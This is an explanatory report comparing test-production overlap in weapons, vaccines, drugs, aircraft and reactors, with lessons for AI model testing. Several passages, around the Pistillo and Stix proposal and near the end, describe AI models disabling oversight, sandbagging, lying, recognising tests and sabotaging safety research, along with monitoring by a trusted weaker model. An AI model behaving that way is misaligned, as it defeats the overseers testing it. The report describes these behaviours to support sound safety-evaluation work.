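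### Time that a late start recovers

Starting a training run six weeks later may delay the finished model by less than six weeks. The later run can use better methods and chips, so it may need less time to reach the same result.

This idea lies behind the limit of about nine months that Epoch AI expects for training runs. Suppose a developer has a fixed deadline D and starts training at time S. The run lasts D − S, and better methods and chips increase the useful work done per dollar in each unit of time by a factor of e^(gS). The total is proportional to

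(D − S) × e^(gS)

Starting later gives the developer better tools but less time to use them. The total is greatest when D − S = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that better methods make training three times as efficient each year and that chip performance at a given price grows 1.35 times a year. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 a year, so 1/g is 8.6 months. Given the uncertainty in these estimates, 1/g ranges from 6.1 to 14.2 months.

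The same rates show how much of a delay a developer might recover. The table applies them to a run that would have taken 26 weeks and starts six weeks late. It assumes that the developer spends at the planned rate and that the finished model is as good as the original would have been. The last two columns use the earlier invented example, in which each week's delay to the finished model costs $20 million.

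| Improvement per year | Weeks late at the finish | Cost of waiting | Break-even L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | $120 million | $2.0 billion |
| Methods 2x | 4.0 | $80 million | $1.2 billion |
| Methods 3x | 2.9 | $58 million | $0.76 billion |
| Methods 3x, chips 1.35x | 2.1 | $43 million | $0.45 billion |

Under Epoch AI's central estimates, the developer recovers almost four of the six weeks, and waiting becomes worthwhile at less than a quarter of the original level of harm. Those estimates assume smooth progress, but new chips arrive every year or two. A six-week delay will usually bring no better hardware, so the figures for methods alone are a better guide.

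*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, from a 2023 mentoring programme between Epoch AI and students at Harvard, tested the original version of the model on data from 95 training runs. The chips were on average 2.54 years out of date, which roughly halved the computing power per dollar. Longer runs did not use less efficient chips, which they would have if developers were trading training time against hardware efficiency. Members of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, also said that researchers didn't plan around future improvements because they were too hard to predict.

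The project's author was more than 95% confident that the model did not describe how developers had chosen the length of their runs. However, the longest run in the data took six months, which was consistent with all but the shortest of the model's four upper limits. How much a delay sets developers back depends less on how they choose the length of a run than on whether they can use the improvements that arrive while they wait. The evidence on old chips is another reason to leave hardware out of the calculation, but it doesn't rule out a gain from better methods.

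That gain shrinks if a developer can adopt new methods partway through a run, because starting early is then less of a disadvantage. The EleutherAI members said researchers sometimes did this, and Epoch AI now thinks developers can also add new chips during training. The table therefore probably overstates the time recovered.

A developer also has to keep improving its methods while it waits. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research while it delayed pretraining, and that Amodei expected this to recover some of the lost time but far from all of it. A developer that also stopped this research, or moved many of the researchers to other work, would recover less.

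## Weapons bought before testing was finished

The US Department of Defense has argued for decades about how many units of a weapon to buy before it knows the weapon works. The word "concurrency" dates from the 1950s, when General Bernard Schriever's Air Force missile programme developed, tested and produced ballistic missiles at the same time in a race with the Soviet Union. David Packard, deputy secretary of defense from 1969 to 1971, promoted the opposite policy, "fly before you buy", after large cost overruns in the 1960s. He wanted contractors to build and fly prototypes before the department committed to production.

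### The order the law requires

US law now allows some overlap between production and testing but limits it. Engineers use developmental tests to learn whether a design works and what to change. Low-rate initial production, a small early run of the weapon, comes before operational tests, which show whether the weapon is effective under realistic combat conditions. Full-rate production may begin only after the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is independent of the programme, reports the results to the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

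Section 4171 of the U.S. Code, *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, bars a major weapon from going beyond low-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing. It doesn't stop a programme from starting low-rate production while developmental tests continue. The *Legislation* page of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) lists another section that requires survivability and lethality tests before full-scale production.

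Congress passed the rule on low-rate production in 1989. The U.S. Code (2020) allows the department to build the minimum quantity it needs to supply representative weapons for operational tests, establish a production base, and allow an orderly increase in the production rate. The law sets no maximum, but if the quantity exceeds 10% of the planned total, the Secretary must give Congress the reasons. The U.S. Code's *Major systems* section has a looser definition for ships and satellites, which refers to preserving the production base and doesn't mention test articles.

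### How the F-35 got ahead of its tests

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds in three versions, for the Air Force, the Marine Corps and the Navy. Development began in 2001. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, objected early and repeatedly to the overlap between testing and production.

GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2006) describes a plan to start production in 2007, when less than 1% of flight tests would be complete and no production-standard prototype of any version would have flown. An aircraft with all its systems working together would first fly in 2011. By then the department expected to have ordered 190 aircraft for about $26 billion, and by the planned end of testing in 2013 it would have bought 424 for about $49 billion. Some industry officials told the auditors that a design change could cost 10 to 1,000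 times as much once production was under way. The top of that range is far above the German carmaker's 10x-rule.

GAO recommended delaying production until flight tests had shown that the complete aircraft worked. The department partly agreed but kept its schedule, saying it had balanced the risks. In 2007 GAO proposed a limit of 24 aircraft a year, and the department refused. The following year the programme cut its test resources to rebuild a financial reserve that had fallen to about $400 million. The department later paid for more test aircraft and more time, after it had already started buying jets.

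By 2012 the department had restructured the programme and raised its cost estimate to $395.7 billion, 42% more than the 2007 estimate, according to GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2012). Full-rate production had slipped six years, to 2019. Developmental flight testing was about 21% complete, with the hardest parts still to come. A department review in November 2011 had found that problems were emerging at a rate more typical of an early design. The reviewers concluded that this supported "serious reconsideration of procurement and production planning".

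The department had already begun to buy fewer aircraft. In 2002 it planned to have 1,591 by 2017, but by 2012 it had cut that to 365. Defense Daily reported that Vice Admiral David Venlet, who ran the programme, predicted that concurrency would last until about the beginning of 2015 and then "recede rapidly". But the estimated cost of fixing aircraft already bought was still rising in 2016, partly because flight tests had found unexpected problems with the F-35C's outer wings and the F-35B's landing gear.

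GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2017) estimates that the department would have bought 584 aircraft by the end of operational testing if that testing ran into 2020. This was nearly a quarter of the planned US fleet of 2,457, and more than twice the share at which the law requires an explanation. Testing continued past 2020, and the department did not approve full-rate production until March 2024. In the years before that approval, Lockheed Martin built hundreds of aircraft in what was classed as low-rate production, so the program complied with the rule against full-rate production.

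The department also had some freedom to decide what counted as passing. In 2018 GAO recommended fixing all critical deficiencies before full-rate production. The department objected to the word "fixing", and GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2018) recommends "resolving" the deficiencies instead. Under the department's definition, it could resolve a deficiency by fixing it, approving a workaround, or formally accepting it.

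### Which costs came from overlap

The 42% increase is a poor measure of what overlap cost, because the F-35 had many other problems. The department started development without mature technologies or a sound design, and it underestimated the price of building the aircraft. GAO's 2012 figures list separately one cost that overlap plainly caused, which was retrofitting finished aircraft to fix faults found in tests.

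| Cost | Amount | Caused by overlap? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrofits to aircraft in the first four orders | $373 million | Yes |
| Government's share of cost overruns on those orders | $672 million | Partly |
| Increase in the programme's total estimate, 2007–2012 | $117.2 billion | Partly, by an unknown amount |

The contract overruns came mainly from parts shortages, poor quality and work done out of sequence. The overlap between testing and production also contributed, because Lockheed Martin had to change its production line as tests revealed faults.

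Some later repairs fixed manufacturing mistakes that finishing the flight tests before production would not have prevented. In 2016 officials found that a supplier had used the wrong insulation on coolant tubes in 57 aircraft, which the services had to ground. In 2017 the Air Force found corrosion on aircraft where Lockheed Martin had left out a coat of primer.

By 2017 GAO put the total cost of retrofits at $1.77 billion for 285 aircraft, including some for other countries. That is about $6 million per aircraft, about the same as in the first four orders. The retrofit total was less than 0.5% of the programme's estimated cost, then $379 billion. In 2018 the retrofit estimate fell to $1.4 billion. These estimates allow for faults that testers haven't found yet, so they can go down as well as up.

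The department would probably have paid much more for retrofits if it had kept to its original purchasing plan. Retrofitting 1,591 aircraft at $6 million each would have cost nearly $10 billion. This figure is rough, since later aircraft should need fewer changes, but it shows how much the retrofit cost depended on the number of aircraft built.

Retrofits were the most visible problem caused by the overlap between testing and production, but not the only one. In 2012 GAO attributed most of the programme's instability to this overlap, which also delayed deliveries, pilot training and the preparation of bases. Operational testing was delayed too, because it required 23 aircraft, many of them from early production. In early 2017 those aircraft still needed 155 retrofits between them, and some of the work was not due to finish until late 2018.

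The department also had to decide what to do with its oldest jets. POGO's *$21 Billion Worth of F-35 Concurrency Orphans*, a 2017 article by a watchdog group critical of the programme, reported that officials were considering leaving 108 early Air Force jets without the upgrades needed for full combat capability. The Marine Corps and Navy had bought 81 more in the same period. The $21 billion is what the 108 jets cost to buy, which overstates the loss because the Air Force could still use them for training. The programme office replied that it was not aware of any option being considered at the time to leave the jets as they were, and that its analysis favoured upgrading them.

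POGO also argues that early production makes a weapon politically harder to cancel, because the government has already spent the money and created the jobs.

### Block 3F and its successor

The F-35's software is a closer parallel to AI models than its wings or landing gear are. Developers released it in versions called blocks, each of which built on the one before. Block 3F was the last version in the original programme and was supposed to give the aircraft its full fighting ability. Block 4 would add new capabilities through software and hardware.

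Work on earlier blocks had repeatedly held up later ones. In 2012 Block 2 was behind schedule partly because the programme had moved resources to fix Block 1. To stay on schedule, managers also postponed some Block 1 features to Block 2 and some Block 2 features to Block 3, which left more work for the most complicated versions.

The same thing happened in 2016, when developers were testing Block 3F alongside an earlier version, Block 3i, to save time. The 3i software kept shutting down and restarting unexpectedly. The Air Force wanted to declare its first F-35s ready for service that August, so managers stopped work on 3F and moved people and equipment to repairing 3i. The final planned version of 3F then reached flight testing in late November instead of February.

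The final planned version of 3F contained all 332 planned capabilities, but some did not work properly. In October 2016 the F-35 had more than 1,200 open deficiencies. Officials rated 276 of them as critical or of significant concern, and that version of 3F included fixes for fewer than half of the 276.

The programme expected to complete developmental testing in October 2017. To do that, it would have had to complete 384 test points a month, but its historical average was 220. A test point is one planned check of how the aircraft's systems perform in flight. The programme also assumed that new discoveries would increase the number of test points by 42%, although the past increase had been 63%. GAO predicted from the historical figures that testing would finish in May 2018.

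The department nevertheless planned to ask contractors for Block 4 proposals in mid-2017. That April, GAO advised it to wait at least until it had finished developmental testing and verified that all the 3F capabilities worked as intended. (A year earlier, GAO had advised managing Block 4 as a separate programme with its own budget and schedule.) Block 3F was the foundation for Block 4, so a fault found late in testing might change what Block 4 needed to do or require new technology, and contractors could then be bidding for the wrong work.

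GAO also had a financial reason. Block 4 would need more than $600 million in the 2018 financial year, when the department might not have enough money to finish the original programme, which Block 4 depended on.

The department rejected the advice. It said contracts take time to arrange, so it had to request proposals before testing ended to let the developers move smoothly from one block to the next. It also said waiting would leave pilots less able to survive against new missiles, air defences and fighters, and would make partner countries miss their deadlines. Officials still aimed to request proposals before the end of 2017.

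Testing then fell further behind, and the department reconsidered. In 2018 GAO reported that the department had delayed Block 4, as GAO had recommended, and now planned to award the development contract in June 2019. The delay gave the department about ten more months to finish the original programme. It also planned to divide Block 4 into smaller sets of capabilities and to develop, test and deliver them in parallel, which GAO thought might get them to pilots sooner.

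Some work on Block 4 continued in the meantime. The department had been paying contractors to develop the technology since 2015, and by the end of the 2017 financial year the United States and its partners had spent $427 million on this early work. Even after the delay, the department was asking for another $278 million before it had a full cost estimate and schedule. GAO warned that this could repeat the mistakes of the original F-35.

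By 2019 the estimated cost of developing Block 4 had risen by more than $1.5 billion, to $12.1 billion, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2020). Developers expected to keep working on it until 2026. These figures don't show whether the delay helped, since nobody can know what Block 4 would have cost if the department had requested proposals in 2017. The earlier blocks provide stronger evidence, because the newer version fell behind each time managers took resources from it to repair the older one.

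### The case for overlap

One troubled aircraft is not enough evidence that overlap usually makes weapons more expensive. Studies of groups of weapons programmes by the Congressional Budget Office in 1988 and by Birchler, Christle and Groo in 2011 both found that the amount of overlap was, by itself, a poor predictor of cost growth.

Those results suggest that more overlap doesn't always mean higher costs, but they don't show that overlap is harmless. Birchler and colleagues measured overlap by the share of development money that Congress authorised in the same years as production money, so a programme producing a nearly finished design could score the same as one still discovering basic faults. Managers may also choose more overlap when they expect fewer problems, which would hide some of the harm in a comparison between programmes.

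The F-35 had an immature design and extensive overlap between testing and production, and GAO blames the combination. GAO preferred the approach used for the F-16, an earlier fighter that the Air Force improved in stages. The first F-16s entered service about four years after development began, and the programme delivered 2,200 aircraft over roughly 30 years. The Air Force bought large numbers of each version while developers prepared the next, so generations also overlapped, but each version added only technology that was ready.

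Overlap makes more sense when an enemy is gaining ground. In the waiting inequality, the harm from each week's delay would then include the greater danger to people the weapon was meant to protect. Schriever's missile programme accepted waste for this reason, and the Defense Department made a similar argument for Block 4. But an early weapon gives little protection if it can't do its job. According to POGO, the Pentagon's testing office said pilots flying the Block 2B version of the F-35 would have to avoid combat and rely on other friendly forces. The Marine Corps had declared its first F-35s ready with that version in 2015.

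Buying the F-35 before testing was finished did not get it into service on time either. The services originally expected their first usable aircraft between 2010 and 2012, but the Marine Corps got its first in 2015 and the Air Force in 2016. The aircraft might have arrived even later if buying had waited for testing. But any estimate of the time saved by buying early should also count the time that repairs take away from testing.

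### What carries over to AI

The retrofit bill has no close equivalent in AI, because a developer can replace every copy on its own servers at once. Two of the legal reasons for low-rate production are also weaker for AI. The military needs to build several aircraft before it can test the production version, while an AI developer has the finished model when training ends and doesn't need a production line to copy it. The developer may still learn something from a limited release that it could not learn in a laboratory.

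The experience with Block 3F and Block 4 applies better to AI. A developer that builds a successor on a model it is still testing may also have to change its plans and move researchers back to the older model if the tests find a fault. An AI model can also write code for its successor or help test it, which adds a danger that the F-35 did not have.

GAO's advice on Block 4 was a form of gated overlap. The department could continue early research but would delay one commitment, the request for proposals, until it had specific test results. The F-35 also shows why an AI developer using such a gate should define beforehand what counts as finished testing and limit the work allowed before the gate. Otherwise it could accept a serious fault without fixing it, or let a small trial grow until it was hard to stop.

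In *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, Pistillo and Stix (2025) propose using both of the military's kinds of testing on AI models that defence and intelligence agencies buy. Pistillo and Stix work with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, meaning that a model pursues unintended goals while hiding its abilities or aims.

Under the proposal, an agency would first run developmental tests in a controlled environment. These would check whether the model misbehaved, for example by disabling its oversight, deliberately underperforming or lying, and whether the agency's safeguards would contain it if it did. Only a model that seemed reliable enough would move on to operational tests, which would repeat the checks in realistic conditions, starting with unclassified information and low-risk tasks such as automating documents. The agency would gradually give the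 model more access.

Suspicious behaviour would send the model back to developmental testing. A weaker but more trusted model could monitor for it, and when it flagged an output, testers could save everything that had led up to that point. Unlike aircraft testers, who can't restart a flight from the moment something went wrong, they could then run thousands of simulations from there to see what the model might have done next.

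Pistillo and Stix also want agencies to set acceptable failure rates before testing starts, possibly zero for uses such as warfare. They concede that researchers cannot yet identify a precise threshold for scheming, so they suggest a range that would at least rule out clearly unacceptable models. They know of no test that can guarantee a model is reliable, though tests can find signs that it isn't. Realistic tests are also difficult to build because models are getting better at recognising them, a problem that doesn't arise with aircraft.

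Their proposal covers an agency's decision to use a model, so it would not by itself stop a developer from building a successor too soon, but it would give the agency some influence over the developer. They recommend writing the acceptable failure rates into the contract for a prototype. An agency could then refuse to award the production contract if the model exceeded those rates.

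## Testing rules for medicines, aircraft and reactors

The US Defense Department bought the F-35 and decided which of its faults were acceptable. A company that wants to sell a medicine, an airliner or power from a nuclear reactor needs approval from a separate regulator. All three industries start some work before the tests finish, and the results of starting early depend largely on whether the untested product can hurt anyone in the meantime.

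### How clinical trials limit exposure

A drug company first tests a new medicine on cells and animals. It then notifies the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to object before the company can start giving the medicine to people. Trials in people normally have three phases before approval. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) gives the usual number of participants in each.

| Phase | Volunteers | Main purpose |
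|---|---|---|
| 1 | Usually fewer than 100 healthy people | Check safety and see how side effects change with the dose |
| 2 | A few dozen to several hundred | Look for signs that the medicine works and for common short-term side effects |
| 3 | Several hundred to thousands, including people at higher risk | Measure safety and effectiveness in a larger group |

The results of each phase determine whether the next goes ahead. The company enrols thousands of people only after smaller groups have shown some benefit and no unacceptable harm, so a dangerous medicine should injure few people before the company stops the trials. Testing in this order also saves money. Two vaccine makers told GAO that each phase helps them judge whether the next will succeed, and that the later phases are the most expensive.

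### Vaccines made before the results

In 2020 the US government paid for Covid-19 vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. Between March and November it awarded six companies an estimated $12.8 billion, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021). The money was for developing, making or buying an initial 600 million doses. Companies began large-scale production during the trials, but the public could not receive a vaccine until the FDA had authorised it. It authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December, and vaccinations began three days later.

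The contracts divided the financial risk differently. Pfizer would get $19.50 a dose for 100 million doses, but only after authorisation and on delivery, so it would bear most of the loss if its vaccine failed. Moderna received payments for reaching milestones, with or without authorisation, which gave it cash to expand production. By late March 2021 AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi still had no authorisation, and their initial production awards totalled $4.6 billion.

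In the waiting inequality, L was close to zero for this early production, because a dose in a freezer can't harm anyone. The government risked losing money, but each week of delay risked many lives. Between 5 February and 27 March 2021, the United States reported about 13,000 Covid-19 deaths a week. If a life is worth $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use to assess safety rules, losing all $12.8 billion would have been as bad as about 1,300 deaths. Paying early was therefore worthwhile if it prevented at least a tenth of one week's deaths.

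The companies also overlapped their trials. All five that had begun phase 3 by January 2021 did so before completing phase 1. One company took three weeks to review its phase 2 data and start moving to phase 3, although the review alone might normally take six months. Every company still collected safety and antibody results from a small group before it enrolled thousands of people. The companies needed these results to start phase 3, but they could continue following the first volunteers after it began.

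Starting early did not solve every production problem. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what Pfizer and Moderna were due to deliver by the end of March. Poor quality control also ruined vaccine at a Baltimore plant run by Emergent BioSolutions, a contractor for Janssen and AstraZeneca. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022) put the total waste at 525 million doses. Clinical trials can't prevent such losses because they test the vaccine, not every factory that will make it.

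Trials are also unlikely to detect very rare side effects. Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine caused about 11 suspected cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, per million doses. A trial that gave 20,000 people one dose each would have only about a 20% chance of including at least one case. Regulators therefore keep monitoring medicines after authorizing them. In April 2021, US health agencies recommended pausing Janssen's vaccine after six reported cases of a rare, severe type of blood clot.

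### Drugs sold before the final trial

The FDA's accelerated approval programme, introduced in 1992, lets patients use a drug before its final trials have finished. The drug must treat a serious disease, and the company can rely on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients benefit.

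Drug companies often finish confirmatory trials late. In *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) counted 278 accelerated approvals by the end of 2021. Of these, 104 had unfinished confirmatory trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original deadline. Four were between five and almost 12 years late. From 2018 to 2021, the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials.

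Deshmukh and colleagues found a higher rate of lateness than the inspector general did. According to Eglovitch (2023), companies missed the deadline for more than half of the confirmatory studies and faced few consequences. The inspector general's figure covers only unfinished trials, while Deshmukh and colleagues also counted trials that companies finished late.

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* followed 46 cancer drugs that the FDA had given accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 19 had failed to improve survival or quality of life in confirmatory trials, and results for another seven were not yet available. The FDA had nevertheless converted 63% of the 46 to regular approval (AACR, 2024). This was possible because confirmatory trials can also use surrogate endpoints.

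Some patients would also have died sooner if regulators had waited for better evidence. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates that early access gave 178,708 Medicare patients a total of about 76,000 more years of life, at an extra cost to Medicare of $20.1 billion, or roughly $263,000 per year gained. But three approvals accounted for 68% of the gain, and more than half of the patients took drugs for uses with no proven survival benefit. About 17% took drugs for uses that the company or the FDA later withdrew.

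The FDA's record on accelerated approval of cancer drugs supports early access to the best drugs, but not taking years to identify them. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) examined 166 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 to regular approval, 30 had been withdrawn and 34 were awaiting a final decision. Among the 102, conversion took a median of 2.8 years if the confirmatory trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval and 5.6 years if it wasn't, partly because the trials already running had a head start. Drugs with a large proven benefit also reached regular approval sooner, so a long delay may be a sign of a smaller benefit.

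In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before accelerated approval, or start within a set time afterwards. The law also made it easier to withdraw a drug that fails. The trial requirement should shorten some of the longest delays, but it affects a minority of cases, since 79% of the conversions to regular approval that Tibau and colleagues studied already had a trial running. In January 2025 the inspector general still described the confirmatory trial, the FDA's main safeguard, as "limited in execution", according to Pharmacy Times (2025).

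The vaccine programme began production before the evidence was complete, whereas accelerated approval lets patients use a drug before then. Once patients are taking a drug, the company has less reason to finish testing it quickly, and a regulator that wants to withdraw it has to take it away from people who want it. A developer that releases an AI model and promises further tests will face the same problem unless it also sets a deadline for them and decides in advance what happens if the model fails.

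### The 737 MAX as a small change

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design separately from its production. A type certificate confirms that the design meets safety standards. To get a production certificate, which allows it to build copies, the manufacturer must show that its factory can reproduce the approved design. Each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate before an airline can use it. A manufacturer can start building before it has the type certificate, but it pays for any changes the FAA then demands.

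The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it delegates much of the work to some of the manufacturer's employees, who examine tests and approve parts of the design on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than an outsider would, but they depend on the manufacturer for their jobs.

A manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft can ask the FAA to amend the existing type certificate. Reviewers then focus on the changes, and the rest of the aircraft can often keep its earlier approval. The FAA first certified Boeing's 737 in 1967 and approved the 737 MAX in 2017 as another version of the same aircraft, although the MAX had larger engines that changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any action by the pilots.

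Two 737 MAX crashes, a Lion Air flight in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered the flight-control software MCAS. FAA (2021) lists the reliance on one sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review. The redesigned software compares two sensors and no longer issues the command repeatedly.

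The FAA asked a panel of experts from ten regulatory bodies to examine how it had approved the Boeing 737 MAX. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), criticised both Boeing and the FAA. According to Reuters, the panel found that nobody had assessed MCAS as "a complete and integrated function" in the documents submitted to the FAA. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reports that Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators about the system.

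AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to judge whether Boeing's plan for certifying it was adequate. The panel also found signs of "undue pressures" on Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. Insurance Journal (2019) reports a further finding that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design.

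On paper, the certification process worked, because Boeing submitted evidence, authorised people accepted it and the FAA issued a certificate before any airline flew the aircraft. The weakness came earlier, when Boeing and the FAA decided how much scrutiny each change needed. If a company describes a change as minor, the regulator assigns fewer specialists to it, which leaves fewer people who might discover that it isn't. Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep the differences small, because airlines would spend less on retraining pilots.

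The FAA had another chance to ground the 737 MAX after the first crash. Instead, on 7 November 2018, it ordered changes to the flight manual that told pilots what to do if the tail's horizontal stabiliser moved when it shouldn't. Airlines kept flying the aircraft, and the second crash came four months later. The authorities then grounded it, for 20 months in the United States. Boeing kept building the aircraft until January 2020 and parked them, which was expensive but could not harm passengers.

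### Licensing a reactor before it exists

A reactor builder can't produce a cheap prototype and test it for years before building the real plant. Under the older US procedure, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first granted a permit to build, often based on a preliminary design. The owner applied for an operating licence later, when much of the plant was already built. If the NRC then found a problem, the owner might have to tear out finished work. By the time the NRC decided whether to grant the operating licence, the owner had already spent billions of dollars.

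The newer procedure makes most of these decisions earlier. The NRC can certify a standard reactor design and approve a site in advance, and it doesn't reopen the issues it has settled when it later reviews a particular plant. It then issues a combined licence for construction and operation. The licence lists the inspections, tests and analyses that the owner must complete during construction, with criteria for passing each. The owner can't load fuel or start the reactor until the NRC has found that the plant meets all the criteria.

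POWER's *Vogtle 3 Gets NRC’s Approval to Begin Operation* reports that Unit 3 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia was the first US reactor with a combined licence to get the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) approval to begin operation. The NRC had issued the licence for Units 3 and 4 in February 2012, so it did not have to reopen the whole design when the plant was nearly complete, and the owner knew throughout construction which tests Unit 3 had to pass.

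The project still finished about seven years late. The original plan was to complete Unit 3 in 2016 and Unit 4 in 2017, according to *Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned* (Nichol, 2022), a presentation for the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute. Unit 3 began commercial operation in 2023 and Unit 4 in 2024. A less authoritative source, EnkiAI's *Southern Company Advanced Reactor Lessons, $36.8 B Vogtle Cost, 7-Year Delay*, puts the total cost at $36.8 billion.

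A reactor design can be certified before it is complete. Certification settles how the reactor will meet safety requirements, but builders also need detailed drawings for pipes, cables and supports. In Reuters Events' *Vogtle's troubles bring US nuclear challenge into focus*, Jigar Shah, then head of the US Energy Department's loans office, listed finishing the design before starting construction as the first lesson of the Vogtle project.

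Changes were frequent, and those that affected the licence needed the NRC's permission. The NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned Report* counts 195 requests to amend the licences for the two units. The list of tests also changed. Roberts's *Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation* reports that the Unit 3 licence began with 875 inspections, tests and analyses and ended with 398. A shorter list does not necessarily mean weaker checks, since one test can cover several criteria, but the owner and the NRC spent time revising what they had agreed in 2012.

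A fixed design also can't prevent careless construction. In 2021 NRC inspectors found that workers had not followed the drawings when installing supports for safety-related cables, although the inspectors rated the fault at their lowest level of significance. ENR reports that state monitors were also concerned that project staff had several times failed to file reports on unexpected events during tests, and had heard a loud bang and seen a pipe move during one pump test.

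Nichol blames regulators for some of the delay, citing 11 months for design approval and eight for the licence. Even together, these 19 months are less than a quarter of the roughly seven years by which each unit was late. His complaint about minor changes is more persuasive, because if every small correction needs formal approval, approving an unfinished design early can slow construction without making the plant safer.

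Building the same design twice did shorten testing and inspection. Hot functional testing, which runs the plant's systems at operating temperature and pressure before fuel is loaded, took 94 days on Unit 3 and 42 on Unit 4. The NRC spent about 34,400 hours directly inspecting Unit 3 and 19,100 on Unit 4. But a project with a combined licence can still be cancelled before its builders benefit from what they learn. The owners of V.C. Summer in South Carolina held the same kind of licence for two reactors of the same design, and they abandoned construction in 2017.

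### Conditions for testing first

Testing a product before people use it works best under five conditions, which the three industries meet to different degrees.

| Condition | Medicines | Aircraft | Reactors | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The design stays fixed | Yes, a new drug needs its own trials | Mostly, but new versions keep old approvals | Partly, with many amendments at Vogtle | Briefly |
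| Tests resemble use | Closely, except for rare effects and excluded groups | Closely, if the tests include realistic pilot reactions | Closely, though without fuel at first | Poorly for alignment |
| A failure standard exists in advance | Yes, but weaker for accelerated approval | Yes | Yes, in the licence | For some capabilities |
| The judge is independent | Yes | Partly, because of delegation | Yes | Rarely |
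| Production can go ahead without use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only until staff use the model |

A developer can keep a model's design constant more completely than Boeing can an aircraft's, because every copy has exactly the same weights. But test results also depend on the filters, instructions and tools around the model, which the developer can change at any time. Developers also soon replace each model, and Anthropic has judged some new models partly by how they differed from earlier ones. Reviewers could then repeat the mistake behind the 737 MAX by giving a new ability little attention because they have classified it as a small change.

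The vaccine programme suggests a better way to use old evidence. Several companies began human trials sooner by relying on animal studies of other vaccines that used the same basic technology. One company had more than ten such studies. But the FDA still required phase 3 results for each new vaccine before authorising it. An AI developer could similarly use results from the current model to decide which early tests the successor can skip, but still repeat the most important tests in full on the finished successor.

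An AI model may change its behaviour when it recognises a test, whereas a patient's immune system doesn't respond differently because the patient is in a trial. This is less of a problem for capability tests if the testers can get the model to perform as well as it can. Unlike drug companies, AI developers can run a test millions of times and catch failures too rare to show up in a phase 3 trial, but only if the tests include the situations in which the model would fail.

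A test can be unrealistic even when it uses the real machine. Boeing tested real 737 MAX aircraft and assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an MCAS failure. But the crews who faced one had to deal with several alarms at once. For the same reason, tests of an AI model need to include the people who supervise it, especially if the developer's safety argument depends on them noticing a problem.

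The NRC writes its test criteria into a reactor's licence years before the tests. AI developers have similarly set thresholds in advance for certain dangerous abilities. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, for example, covers chemical and biological weapons. Alignment tests usually have no numerical pass mark. When Anthropic raised its assessment of alignment risk in September, it had no published threshold that would have forced it to withdraw a model. OpenAI has said that AI safety cases can't yet match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power.

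A developer can set useful limits before it understands every way a model might fail. For example, it could decide to stop all internal use after one confirmed attempt to sabotage safety research, until someone has explained the attempt. Vogtle shows the risk of writing too many such rules too early. If most of them prove irrelevant, staff will spend their time on exceptions and will struggle to tell a request to drop an important rule from the rest.

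AI developers usually decide for themselves whether their models have passed. METR and the UK AI Security Institute test models, but neither can block a release the way the FDA can refuse to authorise a vaccine. A developer's own testers resemble the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, but they lack a regulator's authority.

Independent judges also need knowledge. The FAA could legally reject MCAS, but it had too few specialists and lacked the information to see the danger. Outside judges of AI models would need access to the strongest internal versions and to the evidence behind the developer's claims. Others would need to see enough of that evidence to check the judges' conclusions, and Anthropic's cuts to METR's report largely prevented such checks.

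Pretraining a successor while the current model is still being tested is like making vaccine doses before the trial results are in. The developer mainly risks its own money, because a finished model in storage is as harmless as a vaccine in a freezer, provided nobody steals it.

The comparison with vaccines stops holding once the company's own staff start using a model. The model can then shape its successor before the public has access to either, whereas a stored vaccine can't help develop the next one. Internal use is closer to accelerated approval than to early manufacture, because the model already has effects while its developer waits for the evidence. A developer that followed the vaccine programme's example could pretrain early, but it wouldn't use a new model in research on its successor until the model had passed its tests.

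## Checks before and during training

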